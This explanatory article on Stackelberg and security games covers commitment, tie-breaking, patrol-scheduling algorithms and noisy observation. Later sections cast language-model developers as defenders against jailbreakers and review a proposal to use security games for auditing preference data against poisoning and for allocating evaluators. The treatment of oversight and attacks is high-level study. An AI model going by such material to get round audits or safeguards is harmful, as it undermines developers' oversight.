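# Stackelberg games between a committed defender and an adaptive attacker

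## The basic game: commitment, best response and the order of moves

A Stackelberg game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. One player, the leader, chooses a course of action and cannot take it back. The other, the follower, sees that choice and then picks the reply that best serves its own interests. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described the model in a 1934 book on market structure, with competing firms in mind, and researchers have since applied it to very different settings. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (Balcan, Fragkia and Harris, 2026) mentions a city that sets road tolls before drivers choose their routes, and a security agency that commits to a patrol strategy before attackers choose a target.

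In the security version, the leader is a defender and the follower is an attacker. Moving first seems to put the defender at a disadvantage, since the attacker can study the defense before acting. Economists mostly describe moving first as an advantage. Both accounts are correct, and the difference between them depends largely on exactly what the follower sees.

### Stackelberg's two firms

Suppose two firms sell the same good, and the price falls as they sell more of it. Each firm's profit per unit is 4,000 minus the total number of units the two firms sell. If one firm sells 1,000 units, the other does best by selling 1,500. In general, a firm's best quantity is half of what remains after subtracting its rival's sales from 4,000. This quantity is the firm's best response, meaning the action with the highest payoff for a player, given what the other player does.

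If the firms choose at the same time, each sells about 1,333 units, because those quantities are best responses to each other, and each firm earns about 1.78 million. If one firm moves first, it can work out how the rival will respond to any quantity and choose the one that earns it the most given that response. It chooses 2,000 units, the rival responds with 1,000, and the leader earns 2 million against the rival's 1 million. Solving the last move first and then working back to the opening move is called backward induction.

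The leader's extra profit depends on its being unable to change its choice. Once the rival has settled on 1,000 units, the leader would rather cut back to 1,500 and earn 2.25 million. A rival who expected the cut would produce more than 1,000, and the leader would lose its advantage. So the model needs a commitment, meaning a policy that the leader fixes in advance and cannot change in response to the follower's move. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) requires both that the leader cannot backtrack and that the follower sees the commitment before moving.

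### A game with four outcomes

A much smaller game is enough to show most of the theory. The leader chooses Up or Down, the follower chooses Left or Right, and each of the four combinations gives each player a payoff, a number for how much that player values the outcome. Each cell below lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

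Conitzer works through the same game with every leader payoff one unit lower, which makes no difference to the reasoning.

If the players move simultaneously, a leader who cannot commit plays Up, because Up pays the leader more than Down in both columns (2 rather than 1, and 4 rather than 3). The follower anticipates this and plays Left, which pays the follower 1 rather than 0. Up and Left is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. It is the only one in this game, and it pays the leader 2.

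The leader would much prefer the right-hand column, but the follower has no reason to choose it while it expects Up. If the leader binds itself to Down, the follower's best response is Right, and the leader gets 3. The leader gives up its better row so that the follower will choose the column the leader prefers. Merely announcing Down would achieve nothing, because the follower would know that a leader still free to choose would switch back to Up and get 4. The follower might threaten to answer Down with Left, but once the leader has moved, carrying out the threat would reduce the follower's payoff to zero.

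So far each player has used a pure strategy, a single action. The leader can also commit to a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over actions. Suppose the leader commits to playing Up with probability *p* and Down otherwise, and the follower learns *p* but must reply before learning which action was drawn. The follower's expected payoff is then *p* from Left and 1 − *p* from Right, so Right is the best response as long as *p* is below one half. Against Right, the leader's expected payoff is 3 + *p*. The leader therefore gains by raising *p*, up to the point where the follower switches to Left.

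| Probability of Up | Follower's payoff from Left | Follower's payoff from Right | Best response | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Right | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Right | 3.4 |
| 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.501 | Right | 3.499 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either | 3.5 or 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Left | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Left | 2 |

The game's Stackelberg equilibrium is the even mixture with the follower playing Right, which combines the leader's best commitment with the follower's best response to it. The leader gets 3.5 and the follower gets 0.5, half of what the follower gets under simultaneous play.

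It matters that the follower sees the probabilities and not the draw. Suppose instead that the leader tosses a fair coin between Up and Down, and the follower sees how it lands before choosing. After Up, the follower plays Left and the leader gets 2. After Down, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 3. The leader averages 2.5, which is less than the 3 from committing to Down. Conitzer notes that, in general, committing to a mixture is different from randomizing over which action to commit to, and that such randomizing can never beat the best pure commitment.

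### Computing the best commitment

When each player has two actions, a small table is enough to find the answer. Larger games need a more efficient method than trying every mixture. Even with probabilities rounded to hundredths, a leader with ten actions has about 4.3 trillion mixtures, and searching them all would give only an approximate answer.

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm gave a much better method in 2006, in *Computing the optimal strategy to commit to*, and Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir gave the same formulation in their own work on commitment. It takes the follower's actions one at a time. For each action *t* it looks for the mixture that pays the leader most among all the mixtures to which *t* is a best response. Write *p*ₛ for the probability that the leader puts on its action *s*, and *u*_L and *u*_F for the payoffs of leader and follower. The problem for a given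 *t* is then

$$\max_{p} \sum_s p_s\, u_L(s,t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s p_s\, u_F(s,t) \ge \sum_s p_s\, u_F(s,t') \ \text{ for every other action } t',$$

where the probabilities are non-negative and add up to one. The objective and the constraints are all linear in the probabilities. That makes the problem a linear program, a type that computers solve quickly even at large sizes. For some follower actions no mixture satisfies the constraints, and the method drops those. Among the rest it keeps the program with the highest optimum.

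The small game needs two programs. For Left, the leader maximizes 1 + *p* subject to *p* ≥ 0.5, which gives *p* = 1 and a payoff of 2. For Right, it maximizes 3 + *p* subject to *p* ≤ 0.5, which gives *p* = 0.5 and a payoff of 3.5. The payoff is higher for Right, so the leader commits to the even mixture.

A two-player Stackelberg game in this form is therefore easy to solve. By contrast, computing even one Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete, which puts it in a class of problems with no known fast algorithm. Small extensions to the Stackelberg game can make it hard to solve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, let the leader also promise payments that depend on the outcome, and find fast algorithms for some versions of the problem and hardness results for others.

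The method also assumes that the follower has few enough actions to check one by one and that the leader knows the follower's payoffs. The first assumption fails when the choices are continuous, as when a defender sets the parameters of a neural network. Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, treat such cases by searching for the solution numerically. They keep the second assumption, which they call the common knowledge hypothesis. It is demanding for a defender because it requires knowing what the attacker wants.

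### What happens at a tie

The leader's payoff of 3.5 in the small game depends on a convention about how the follower breaks ties. At the even mixture the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 3.5 if the follower plays Right but 1.5 if it plays Left. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that an indifferent follower picks the action the leader prefers. A weak Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that it picks the action worst for the leader. In work on continuous problems, these are usually called the optimistic and pessimistic versions. Most of the literature on computing equilibria uses the strong version, which seems an odd assumption about an attacker.

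The standard defense of the convention is that the leader can avoid the tie with almost no loss. By playing Up with probability 0.499 instead of 0.5, the leader makes Right strictly better for the follower and still gets 3.499. It can get as close to 3.5 as it likes without relying on the follower to break ties in its favor. Under the pessimistic rule, this game has no best commitment, because the leader can always get a little closer to 3.5. Von Stengel and Zamir showed that in almost all games, the best payoff the leader can reach when ties are broken in its favor is also the payoff it can approach when they are broken against it.

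Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, accept that result but point out that it concerns the payoff, not the strategy. They call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response to the same commitment that leaves the leader worse off. They prove that when both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the leader's optimal commitment is, with probability one, unique and either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

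This follows from the linear programs. The leader gains by putting more probability on a favorable action until a constraint binds. If the only binding constraints are those that keep probabilities from going below zero, the solution is a pure strategy. In a mixed solution, a best-response constraint must therefore bind too, which means the follower is tied between two actions. If the follower breaks the tie against the leader, the leader's loss is usually not small. When the leader's payoffs range evenly between −*W* and *W*, Bulinski and colleagues show that the chance of a mixed optimum with a loss of Δ or less is at most of the order of Δ/*W*.

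How much this should worry a defender depends on how exactly the follower optimizes. If the leader plays Up with probability 0.499, the follower loses only 0.002 by playing Left, but the leader's payoff drops from 3.499 to 1.499. A slightly careless follower could play Left by accident, and a spiteful one would give up little by doing so on purpose. The leader can protect itself by leaving a wider margin. If the follower might settle for anything within 0.1 of its best payoff, the leader should play Up slightly less than 45 percent of the time, which guarantees it just under 3.45, only about 0.05 less than before. Such robust commitments are harder to find in larger games, and Bulinski and colleagues remark that existing methods for computing them do not scale. Citing earlier work on security games, they also note that practical limits on what a defender can do may rule out the small adjustment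 that breaks the tie, in which case the optimistic prediction can overstate the defender's payoff.

How the follower breaks ties does not matter in zero-sum games, a large class in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. If two replies are equally good for the follower, they also give the leader the same payoff.

### First-mover and second-mover advantage

Matching pennies is one of the simplest zero-sum games. Two players each lay down a coin. If both coins show heads or both show tails, the first player wins a penny from the second; otherwise the second wins a penny from the first. Neither player has a choice that is safe if the other knows it. If the first player commits to heads, the second plays tails and wins. Similarly, if a guard announces which of two doors he will watch, an intruder can use the other.

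The first player can avoid the whole loss by making a mixed commitment to heads with probability one half. The second player knows this probability but does not see the coin, so heads and tails do equally well for the second player, and on average nobody wins anything. A lopsided mixture reduces the loss without removing it. At 60 percent heads, the second player answers with tails and wins 0.2 of a penny per round on average.

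Zero-sum games have a general statement of this pattern. Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the first player's payoff when the first player chooses *x* and the second chooses *y*. Then

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) \;\le\; \min_y \max_x u(x,y).$$

On the left side of the inequality, the first player moves first and the opponent picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent moves first and the first player picks the best reply. The inequality holds because, for any *x* and *y*, the worst payoff from playing *x* is at most *u*(*x*, *y*), and the payoff from the best reply to *y* is at least *u*(*x*, *y*). So in a zero-sum game a player never does worse by moving second. In matching pennies with pure strategies, the left side is −1 and the right side is +1.

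In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which states that in any zero-sum game where each player has finitely many actions, the max-min and min-max payoffs are equal once both players may use mixed strategies. This common payoff is called the value of the game, and it is zero for matching pennies. The order of moves therefore doesn't matter in a zero-sum game, provided that the follower sees only the leader's probabilities. The leader's best mixed commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. Conitzer writes that committing optimally to a mixture in such a game "does not hurt (or help) one bit". The value is what a player can guarantee against the strongest opponent, and a player may do better against a weaker one. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player can do better than an even mixture against someone who always plays scissors.

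Outside zero-sum games the leader can gain from moving first, as the game with four outcomes showed. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proved that, as a set, the leader's equilibrium payoffs under mixed commitment are at least as high as its payoffs in Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. The proof is simple when the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. If the leader commits to its strategy from any Nash equilibrium, every action the follower used in that equilibrium is still a best response. At least one of those actions gives the leader no less than the average over all of them, which is the leader's payoff in the equilibrium, so a follower who breaks ties in the leader's favor will choose an action at least that good for the leader. When ties may go against the leader, the result is weaker, and only the range of payoffs the leader may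 get is at least as favorable as the range across Nash equilibria.

The same holds for correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by ignoring the advice. Conitzer merges the separate linear programs into one, which is the program for the leader's favorite correlated equilibrium without the leader's own obedience constraints, and removing constraints cannot lower the optimum.

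The table compares the two kinds of advantage by giving one player's payoff in each game. This player chooses the row in the first game and wants the coins to match in the second.

| | Commits first to a definite action | Commits first to a mixture | Both move at once | Moves second, after the rival has fixed a definite action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game with four outcomes | 3 | 3.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Matching pennies | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

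The upper row shows the first-mover advantage familiar from economics. The players' interests partly overlap there, since the follower prefers Right when it expects Down and the leader wants it to play Right, so the leader gains by committing to Down. The lower row shows the attacker's second-mover advantage, where the players' interests conflict completely and the first mover has to reveal a definite action. Mixed strategies remove most of the difference between the two cases. A defender who can commit to probabilities and keep the draw hidden loses nothing by moving first, apart from problems with ties between the attacker's best responses. A defender who must commit to a single visible action may do well or badly depending on the game, and does worse the more the game resembles matching pennies. Much of the theory of security consists of finding good mixtures for defenders with too few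 guards to cover every door, and machine-learning researchers have tried to give classifiers the same benefit by randomizing them.

### The released language model as the leader's move

A language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that produces text in answer to what a user types. Its developer usually wants it to withhold some kinds of help, for example with building weapons or breaking into computers. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a language model from helping with harm, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, or checking who holds an account. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in a piece of fiction. Researchers cast the developer as the leader because it has to choose the safeguards before the requests arrive, while an attacker can write the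 jailbreak after trying out the released system. Balcan and colleagues include this case among their applications, noting that AI providers deploy a model before users find adversarial uses for it. Naveiro and Ríos Insua use the same order for predictive models in general, with a defender who picks the parameters and an attacker who observes them and then alters the data. The leader-follower model fits language models well but not perfectly, because the attacker typically sees how the system behaves when probed and not the safeguards themselves, and because developers revise safeguards after release, so their commitment binds only until the next revision.

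## Guarding many targets with limited resources

A defender with fewer guards than doors must leave some doors unwatched at any moment, so it has to choose how often to watch each one. Security researchers model this choice as a security game, a Stackelberg game in which the defender spreads limited resources over a set of targets and an attacker who knows the defender's strategy picks one target to strike. The resources might be police checkpoints or armed marshals, and the targets might be airport terminals or flights.

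### Four payoffs for each target

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) defines a game with *n* targets and *m* defensive resources. Each target has four payoffs, one for the defender and one for the attacker if it is attacked while a resource covers it, and another pair if it is attacked while uncovered. When a target is attacked, the defender does better and the attacker does worse if it is covered. A second resource on the same target has no effect. The payoffs below come from *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009).

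| | Target covered | Target uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender** | 5 | −20 |
| **Attacker** | −10 | 30 |

The defender commits to a mixed strategy over the possible placements of its resources. All that matters to the attacker in that strategy is the coverage of each target, meaning the probability *c*ᵢ that a resource protects target *i*. Write *D* for the defender's payoffs and *A* for the attacker's, with superscripts for covered and uncovered. The expected payoffs from an attack on target *i* are then

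$$D_i(c_i) = c_i D_i^{\text{cov}} + (1-c_i) D_i^{\text{unc}}, \qquad A_i(c_i) = c_i A_i^{\text{cov}} + (1-c_i) A_i^{\text{unc}}.$$

At a coverage of 0.4, the target in the table gives the defender −10 and the attacker 14. If any resource can protect any target, the defender may choose any coverage probabilities that add up to at most *m*. The attacker learns these probabilities by watching, but does not know where the resources are on a given day. It strikes the target with the highest *A*ᵢ and breaks ties in the defender's favor.

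The two players' payoffs need not be opposites. An attacker may care about the cost of mounting an attack or its propaganda value, and neither may matter much to the defender.

### One guard and three targets

Suppose a defender has one guard and three targets worth 6, 3 and 2. If the attacker hits a covered target, the attack fails and neither side gains or loses anything. If the target is uncovered, the attacker gains its full value and the defender loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum.

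If the guard always stands in the same place, the best place is the target worth 6. The attacker then goes to the target worth 3, and the defender loses 3. Any other fixed post leaves the most valuable target open, and the defender loses 6.

The defender can do better by keeping each day's post secret. If the guard spends a share *c* of the days at the first target and the rest at the second, the expected loss is 6(1 − *c*) from an attack on the first target and 3*c* from an attack on the second. If these losses differ, the attacker picks the target with the larger one, and the defender can reduce that loss by moving coverage there. The best share therefore makes them equal, so 6(1 − *c*) = 3*c* and *c* = 2/3. The defender then loses 2 on average from an attack on either target, and also loses 2 from an attack on the third, which is never guarded. Coverage of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 makes the attacker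 indifferent between all three targets and reduces the defender's expected loss from 3 to 2.

The defender can leave the third target open every day because the attacker gains no more there than anywhere else, and covering it would take coverage from a target where the attacker would then gain more. If the guard moves 5 percent of the days from the first target to the third, the loss at the third falls to 1.9, but the loss at the first rises to 2.3 and the attacker would go there instead. If the third target were worth 2.5, it would get coverage of 1/9, and the defender would lose about 2.22. With the original values, a second guard would reduce the loss to 1, with coverage of 5/6, 2/3 and 1/2.

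When the defender randomizes, the probabilities have to take the attacker's reply into account. The table compares four policies for the single guard.

| Policy | Coverage of the targets worth 6, 3 and 2 | Expected loss at each | Loss when the attacker replies best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the first target | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 2 | 3 |
| Equal shares | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 4, 2, 1.33 | 4 |
| Shares in proportion to value | 6/11, 3/11, 2/11 | 2.73, 2.18, 1.64 | 2.73 |
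| Stackelberg equilibrium | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 |

Dividing resources equally among targets does worse than posting a guard who never moves. In *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) object to equal division because it wastes resources on unimportant targets. They also object to weighting each target's share by its value, because an intelligent attacker changes its plan once it knows the weights.

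When the game is not zero-sum, the defender has to consider the attacker's values as well as its own. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, give an example with one guard and two targets. The defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either target, but the attacker gains 3 at target A and only 1 at target B. The best coverage is 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B, which leaves the attacker indifferent. The defender loses 1/4 on average if the attacker chooses A and 3/4 if it chooses B, so it should cover A slightly less to make the attacker prefer A. A defender who considered only its own losses would cover each target half the time, and the attacker would choose A, for an average loss of 1/2. Knowing the attacker's values roughly halves the defender's loss in this game, which gives the attacker a reason to hide them.

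### Solving games with thousands of targets

Conitzer and Sandholm's method solves one linear program for each action of the follower. The attacker has only one action per target, but the defender has one for every possible assignment of resources to targets, and the number of assignments grows very fast. With ten resources and 100 targets, there are about 17 trillion.

DOBSS, an algorithm that Praveen Paruchuri and colleagues published in 2008, addresses a different source of growth, the number of attacker types. A defender often does not know which of several types of attacker it faces, each with its own payoffs. The standard transformation merges the types into one attacker whose actions are plans with a target for each type, so three types and eight targets make 512 plans. DOBSS can keep the types separate because the defender's payoff against the merged attacker equals its average payoff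 against the individual types, weighted by their probabilities. In the same example, it needs only 24 yes-or-no variables, one for each combination of type and target. It solves the game as a single mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, but it still lists every assignment of the defender's resources.

ERASER, an algorithm by Kiekintveld and colleagues, removes that list. An attack's payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether a resource covers it. When an attack on one terminal succeeds, the defender loses the same amount wherever its patrols were at the time. The algorithm can therefore work directly with *n* coverage probabilities and 4*n* payoffs. For a single type of attacker, it solves

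$$\max\ d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i a_i = 1,\quad a_i \in \{0,1\}, \quad \sum_i c_i \le m,\quad 0 \le c_i \le 1,$$

$$d - D_i(c_i) \le (1-a_i)Z, \qquad 0 \le k - A_i(c_i) \le (1-a_i)Z \quad \text{for every target } i.$$

The variable *a*ᵢ is 1 for the target the attacker strikes and 0 for the others. *Z* is a very large number, so the bounds that contain it have no effect at targets the attacker does not strike. At the target it does strike, the constraints cap *d* at the defender's payoff and set *k* equal to the attacker's payoff. Since *k* must also be at least the attacker's payoff at every other target, the attacker's choice is a best response.

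The defender has to turn the coverage probabilities into guard assignments. With two guards and the three targets above, the required coverage is 5/6, 2/3 and 1/2. The guards can leave the first target open on one day in six, the second on one day in three and the third on one day in two, in random order. Kiekintveld and colleagues prove that such a schedule always exists when any resource can protect any target.

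Their ORIGAMI algorithm is faster still, and it works whenever coverage strictly helps the defender and strictly hurts the attacker. It starts with the target the attacker likes best and adds coverage until the next target is equally attractive. In the three-target game, covering the first target half the time reduces the attacker's payoff there to 3, matching the second target. Covering the first target 2/3 of the time and the second 1/3 reduces both payoffs to 2, matching the third, and uses all of the single guard's time. The algorithm doesn't use the defender's payoffs. It makes the attacker's best payoff as low as possible, and under these conditions the resulting coverage is also best for the defender.

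In tests with five resources and 20 targets, DOBSS took 4.68 minutes on average and ERASER took 0.002 seconds. DOBSS ran out of memory on larger games. ERASER solved games with 3,000 targets and 25 resources in about 13 minutes. In a single trial, ORIGAMI solved a game with a million targets and 10,000 resources in an hour and a half.

These speeds depend on resources that can guard any target. An air marshal who flies out also has to fly back, so each tour covers more than one target. Suppose the only possible tours cover targets 1 and 2 or targets 2 and 3. If one marshal covers targets 1 and 3 half the time each, target 2 is covered all the time. Kiekintveld and colleagues extended ERASER to such tours but warn that, for arbitrary tours, the program can produce coverage probabilities that no real schedule achieves. *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017) reported that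 the best exact method for scheduling air marshals could handle at most 200 flights, when about 3,500 international flights left the United States each day.

### When the attacker does not watch

The Stackelberg model assumes that the attacker knows the coverage. Some attackers act without observing it, either because surveillance is expensive or because the guards are undercover, and the defender may not know which kind of attacker it faces. Korzhyk and colleagues ask whether a defender who assumed that the attacker would observe the coverage would regret its strategy if the attacker did not.

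In many security games, the defender can use the same strategy whether or not the attacker can see the coverage. If a resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, every Stackelberg strategy of the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. The equilibria are also interchangeable, meaning that any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other, so the defender does not need to guess which one the attacker will use. The game with one guard and three targets meets the condition. Suppose that an attacker who cannot see the coverage strikes the targets worth 6, 3 and 2 with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. A guard at any of the three then prevents an expected loss of 1, so the defender has no reason to change its coverage of 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

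The result can fail when the defender must cover targets in bundles. In one of the paper's examples, a single resource covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

| Target | Defender's payoff, covered / uncovered | Attacker's payoff, covered / uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 9 | 2 / 5 |
| 2 | −2 / −3 | 3 / 4 |
| 3 and 4, each | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

The defender wants the attacker to choose target 1. If it covers the first pair, targets 1 and 2, with probability *q*, the attacker gets 5 − 3*q* from target 1 and 4 − *q* from target 2, so target 1 is at least as attractive when *q* is at most one half. A committed defender therefore covers the first pair half the time and targets 3 and 4, which the attacker will not strike, the other half. Its payoff is 9.5. If the players move simultaneously, the defender cannot influence the attacker's choice by leaving the first pair uncovered, so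 it has no reason to guard targets 3 and 4. It always covers the first pair, the attacker strikes target 2, and the defender gets −2. If the resource could also cover target 2 alone, the defender would cover targets 1 and 2 together two-thirds of the time and target 2 alone the remaining third, for a payoff of about 9.67. This strategy would be optimal whether or not the attacker observed it.

The result can also fail when the attacker strikes several targets at once, even without bundles. Suppose an attack on one target would be a disaster, and a guard there would hardly limit the damage. A defender whose coverage is visible puts a guard there to send the attacker elsewhere. If the attacker cannot see the coverage, the guard deters nobody and is more useful at another target. In one example with a single guard and two attacks, the defender loses 5 when the attacker sees its commitment and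 12.5 in the simultaneous game.

Korzhyk and colleagues also generated random games with ten targets, 1,000 for each setting. With a single attack, the Stackelberg strategy was also a Nash strategy in more than 94 percent of games, even when the defender had to cover targets in bundles. With two or three attacks, this was true much less often. So a defender who is unsure whether anyone is watching can use the Stackelberg coverage with little risk against a single attack, but with more risk against several.

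### Airports, flights and ports

Three American security organizations have used software built on these games. The police at Los Angeles International Airport adopted ARMOR in August 2007 to randomize where officers set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals the dog patrols visit. The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on commercial flights, began a limited pilot of IRIS in October 2009 to randomize marshals' schedules on international flights. Entering four payoffs by hand for every flight was impractical, so IRIS derives them from attributes of the flights. Since 2011, the US Coast Guard has planned port patrols with PROTECT, which allows for an attacker who sometimes makes mistakes.

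Some published figures for these programs measure use, computing time or money saved rather than security. Jain and colleagues report that officers at the checkpoints ARMOR scheduled had inspected 285,589 vehicles by January 2009, or roughly 550 a day. This shows that the police used the schedules, but not that the checkpoints stopped or deterred anyone the old schedules would have missed. Kiekintveld and colleagues' tests on airport and flight data measured computing time, and the flight examples used hypothetical payoffs. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) write in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* that security games have saved the US government over $100 million, citing two cost-benefit studies from 2020. An agency can save money by planning more cheaply or by doing the same work with fewer people, so these savings do not measure how many attacks were prevented.

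Direct evidence that the schedules prevent attacks would be hard to collect. Terrorist attacks on any one airport are so rare that several years without one are likely under almost any schedule, and an attacker who gives up leaves no record. The case for the schedules is therefore mostly theoretical. If the payoffs are right and the attacker watches, no other coverage does better for the defender. But the payoffs are estimates, and errors in them carry over to the coverage. A more modest argument, which does not depend on the payoffs, is that software avoids the patterns people fall into, even if its weights are somewhat wrong. Jain and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people are bad at producing random sequences and that an observer could learn their patterns. The deployments also show that security agencies can run randomized schedules day to day, but they provide little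 evidence of how many attacks the schedules prevent.

### A proposal for overseeing AI systems

Kim and colleagues propose using security games to oversee AI systems, because developers of language models cannot check all their training data or test every use of a model and so have to choose where to look. One of them, Milind Tambe, led the team behind the airport program. The paper contains no experiments, and it does not set up or solve a game with actual payoffs for any of the three uses it describes. Kim and colleagues argue mainly from the success of deployed security games and the ability of these games to handle large problems. The evidence for that success is thin, as the airport figures show, and the fastest algorithms need simpler conditions than most of the proposed uses would offer.

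The first use is auditing training data. Developers train language models partly on people's judgments about which of two answers is better, often bought from crowd workers. A dishonest worker could submit false judgments. Kim and colleagues cite research in which corrupting 1 to 5 percent of such data noticeably changed a model's outputs. In their game, the defender commits to a randomized auditing policy, and the attacker then chooses which data to corrupt. Although the audits happen after the corruption, the attacker can still respond to the policy if it has learned, for example, whose work the developer tends to recheck.

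Kim and colleagues admit that attackers will rarely see the whole auditing policy. They treat full visibility as a cautious assumption and expect a policy that holds up against a partial leak to also hold up in easier conditions. That is correct in a zero-sum game, because the defender's coverage limits its loss whatever the attacker does, but it is less certain in other games. Someone who poisons data usually corrupts many items, and Korzhyk and colleagues found that the defender's Stackelberg strategy is often no longer a Nash strategy when the attacker can strike several targets at once. Kim and colleagues also note that a developer needs to know how much each corrupted item changes the model's behavior to set the payoffs. The developer would have to estimate this from noisy data that change over time, with annotators who may be working together.

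The second use is assigning evaluators before a model's release. The targets are areas of use such as coding, medicine and law, and the resources are human experts or weaker language models that test the system in each area. Errors may be less frequent in medicine than in coding but much more harmful. The attacker represents either a person who exploits a lightly tested area or uncertainty about where the model will fail.

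The best coverage depends on whether an attacker exploits faults or they arise by chance. Suppose that one evaluator can test one of three areas, with losses of 6, 3 and 2 if a fault goes unnoticed. Against an attacker who seeks out the weakest area, the best strategy is to test the areas with probabilities 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which gives an expected loss of 2. If a fault is instead equally likely to arise in each area by chance, this strategy still loses 2 on average, but always testing the first area loses only 5/3. Treating chance as an opponent therefore increases the expected loss, because the defender guards against an attacker who isn't there. If the evaluator catches only half of the faults in the area it tests, the best strategy against a real attacker is to always test the first area rather than randomize, which gives an expected loss of 3.

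Kim and colleagues acknowledge that human reviewers, weaker models and automated tests make different kinds of errors, and that no common framework exists for treating them as resources in one game. They also note that many tasks combine several steps or tools, so it is unclear what should count as a single target. This matters for computation because ERASER's compact form requires an attack's payoffs to depend only on the attacked target and its coverage. The payoffs should reflect rare disasters as well as average errors. Developers also have little data on how real attackers choose.

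The third use is deciding which model handles which task. Companies increasingly run several models that differ in cost and reliability, and they cannot afford to use the best one for everything. The defender assigns models to tasks, and an attack is either a malicious prompt aimed at a task handled by a weaker model or an ordinary failure on such a task. The system would have to assign models in real time, before anyone knows how reliable each one is at each task, and learn the payoffs as it goes. Listing the targets may be the hardest part, since they are not a known, fixed set like an airport's terminals. Kim and colleagues describe the tasks that people give to language models as vast and open-ended, with failures that may be subtle or appear only when several models interact. A developer would therefore have to draw up its own list of targets and revise it as new kinds of failure or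 jailbreak came to light.

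## Attackers who see imperfectly, make mistakes or hide their aims

The follower in a Stackelberg game has to observe the leader's commitment, know its own payoff from each outcome and work out its best response. The leader has to know the follower's payoffs well enough to predict that response. Real attackers can fail at any of the follower's tasks, and a clever one may fail on purpose. Whether the failure helps or harms the defender depends mostly on how close the game is to zero-sum.

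### Seeing the commitment through noise

The usual reason for assuming that an attacker knows the defender's probabilities is that it can watch the defender many times before acting (Conitzer, 2016, *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*). But attackers rarely observe perfectly, and Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise in what the attacker sees eliminates the first-mover advantage.

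In the game with four outcomes, the leader does best by committing to Down, because the follower then plays Right and the leader gets 3. Suppose the follower sees only a signal of the leader's action, which is correct 99 percent of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader chooses Down, it plays Right whatever the signal, since a signal of Up must be an error. The leader can then switch to Up and get 4, so no equilibrium has the leader choosing Down for certain. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is Up and Left, which gives the leader 2, the same as if the follower had seen nothing. Similarly, an attacker who is certain that a guard is on duty will still believe it after failing to see the guard, so the defender can send the guard elsewhere without changing the attacker's behavior.

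Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed all three equilibria of Bagwell's example with a 99 percent accurate signal. These equilibria carry over to the game with four outcomes because it has the same incentives.

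| Equilibrium | Leader plays Down | Follower plays Right after a signal of Down | Follower plays Right after a signal of Up | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | never | never | never | 2 |
| Low commitment | 1% | 51% | never | 2.01 |
| High commitment | 99% | always | 49% | 2.99 |

Suppose the signal is wrong with probability ε. In the high-commitment equilibrium, the leader plays Down with probability 1 − ε and Up with probability ε. A signal of Up is then equally likely to come from a real Up or a misread Down, so the follower is indifferent between Left and Right. The follower answers that signal with Right with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε), and otherwise with Left. When ε is small, this means playing Left about half the time, which is enough to cancel the leader's gain from playing Up. The probability of Right falls to zero at ε = 1/4, and Turocy finds that the high-commitment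 equilibrium disappears once the signal is less than 75 percent accurate. It returns when the signal is wrong so often that the follower can read it in reverse.

Theory alone does not settle which equilibrium people will play, although van Damme and Hurkens's selection theory picks the high-commitment one. Huck and Müller (1998) tested this in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* with 120 economics students, using a game in which the leader's payoffs are 1.6 times those above. Twenty pairs played at each noise level, with new partners every round. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders chose the Stackelberg action.

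| Chance of a wrong signal | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
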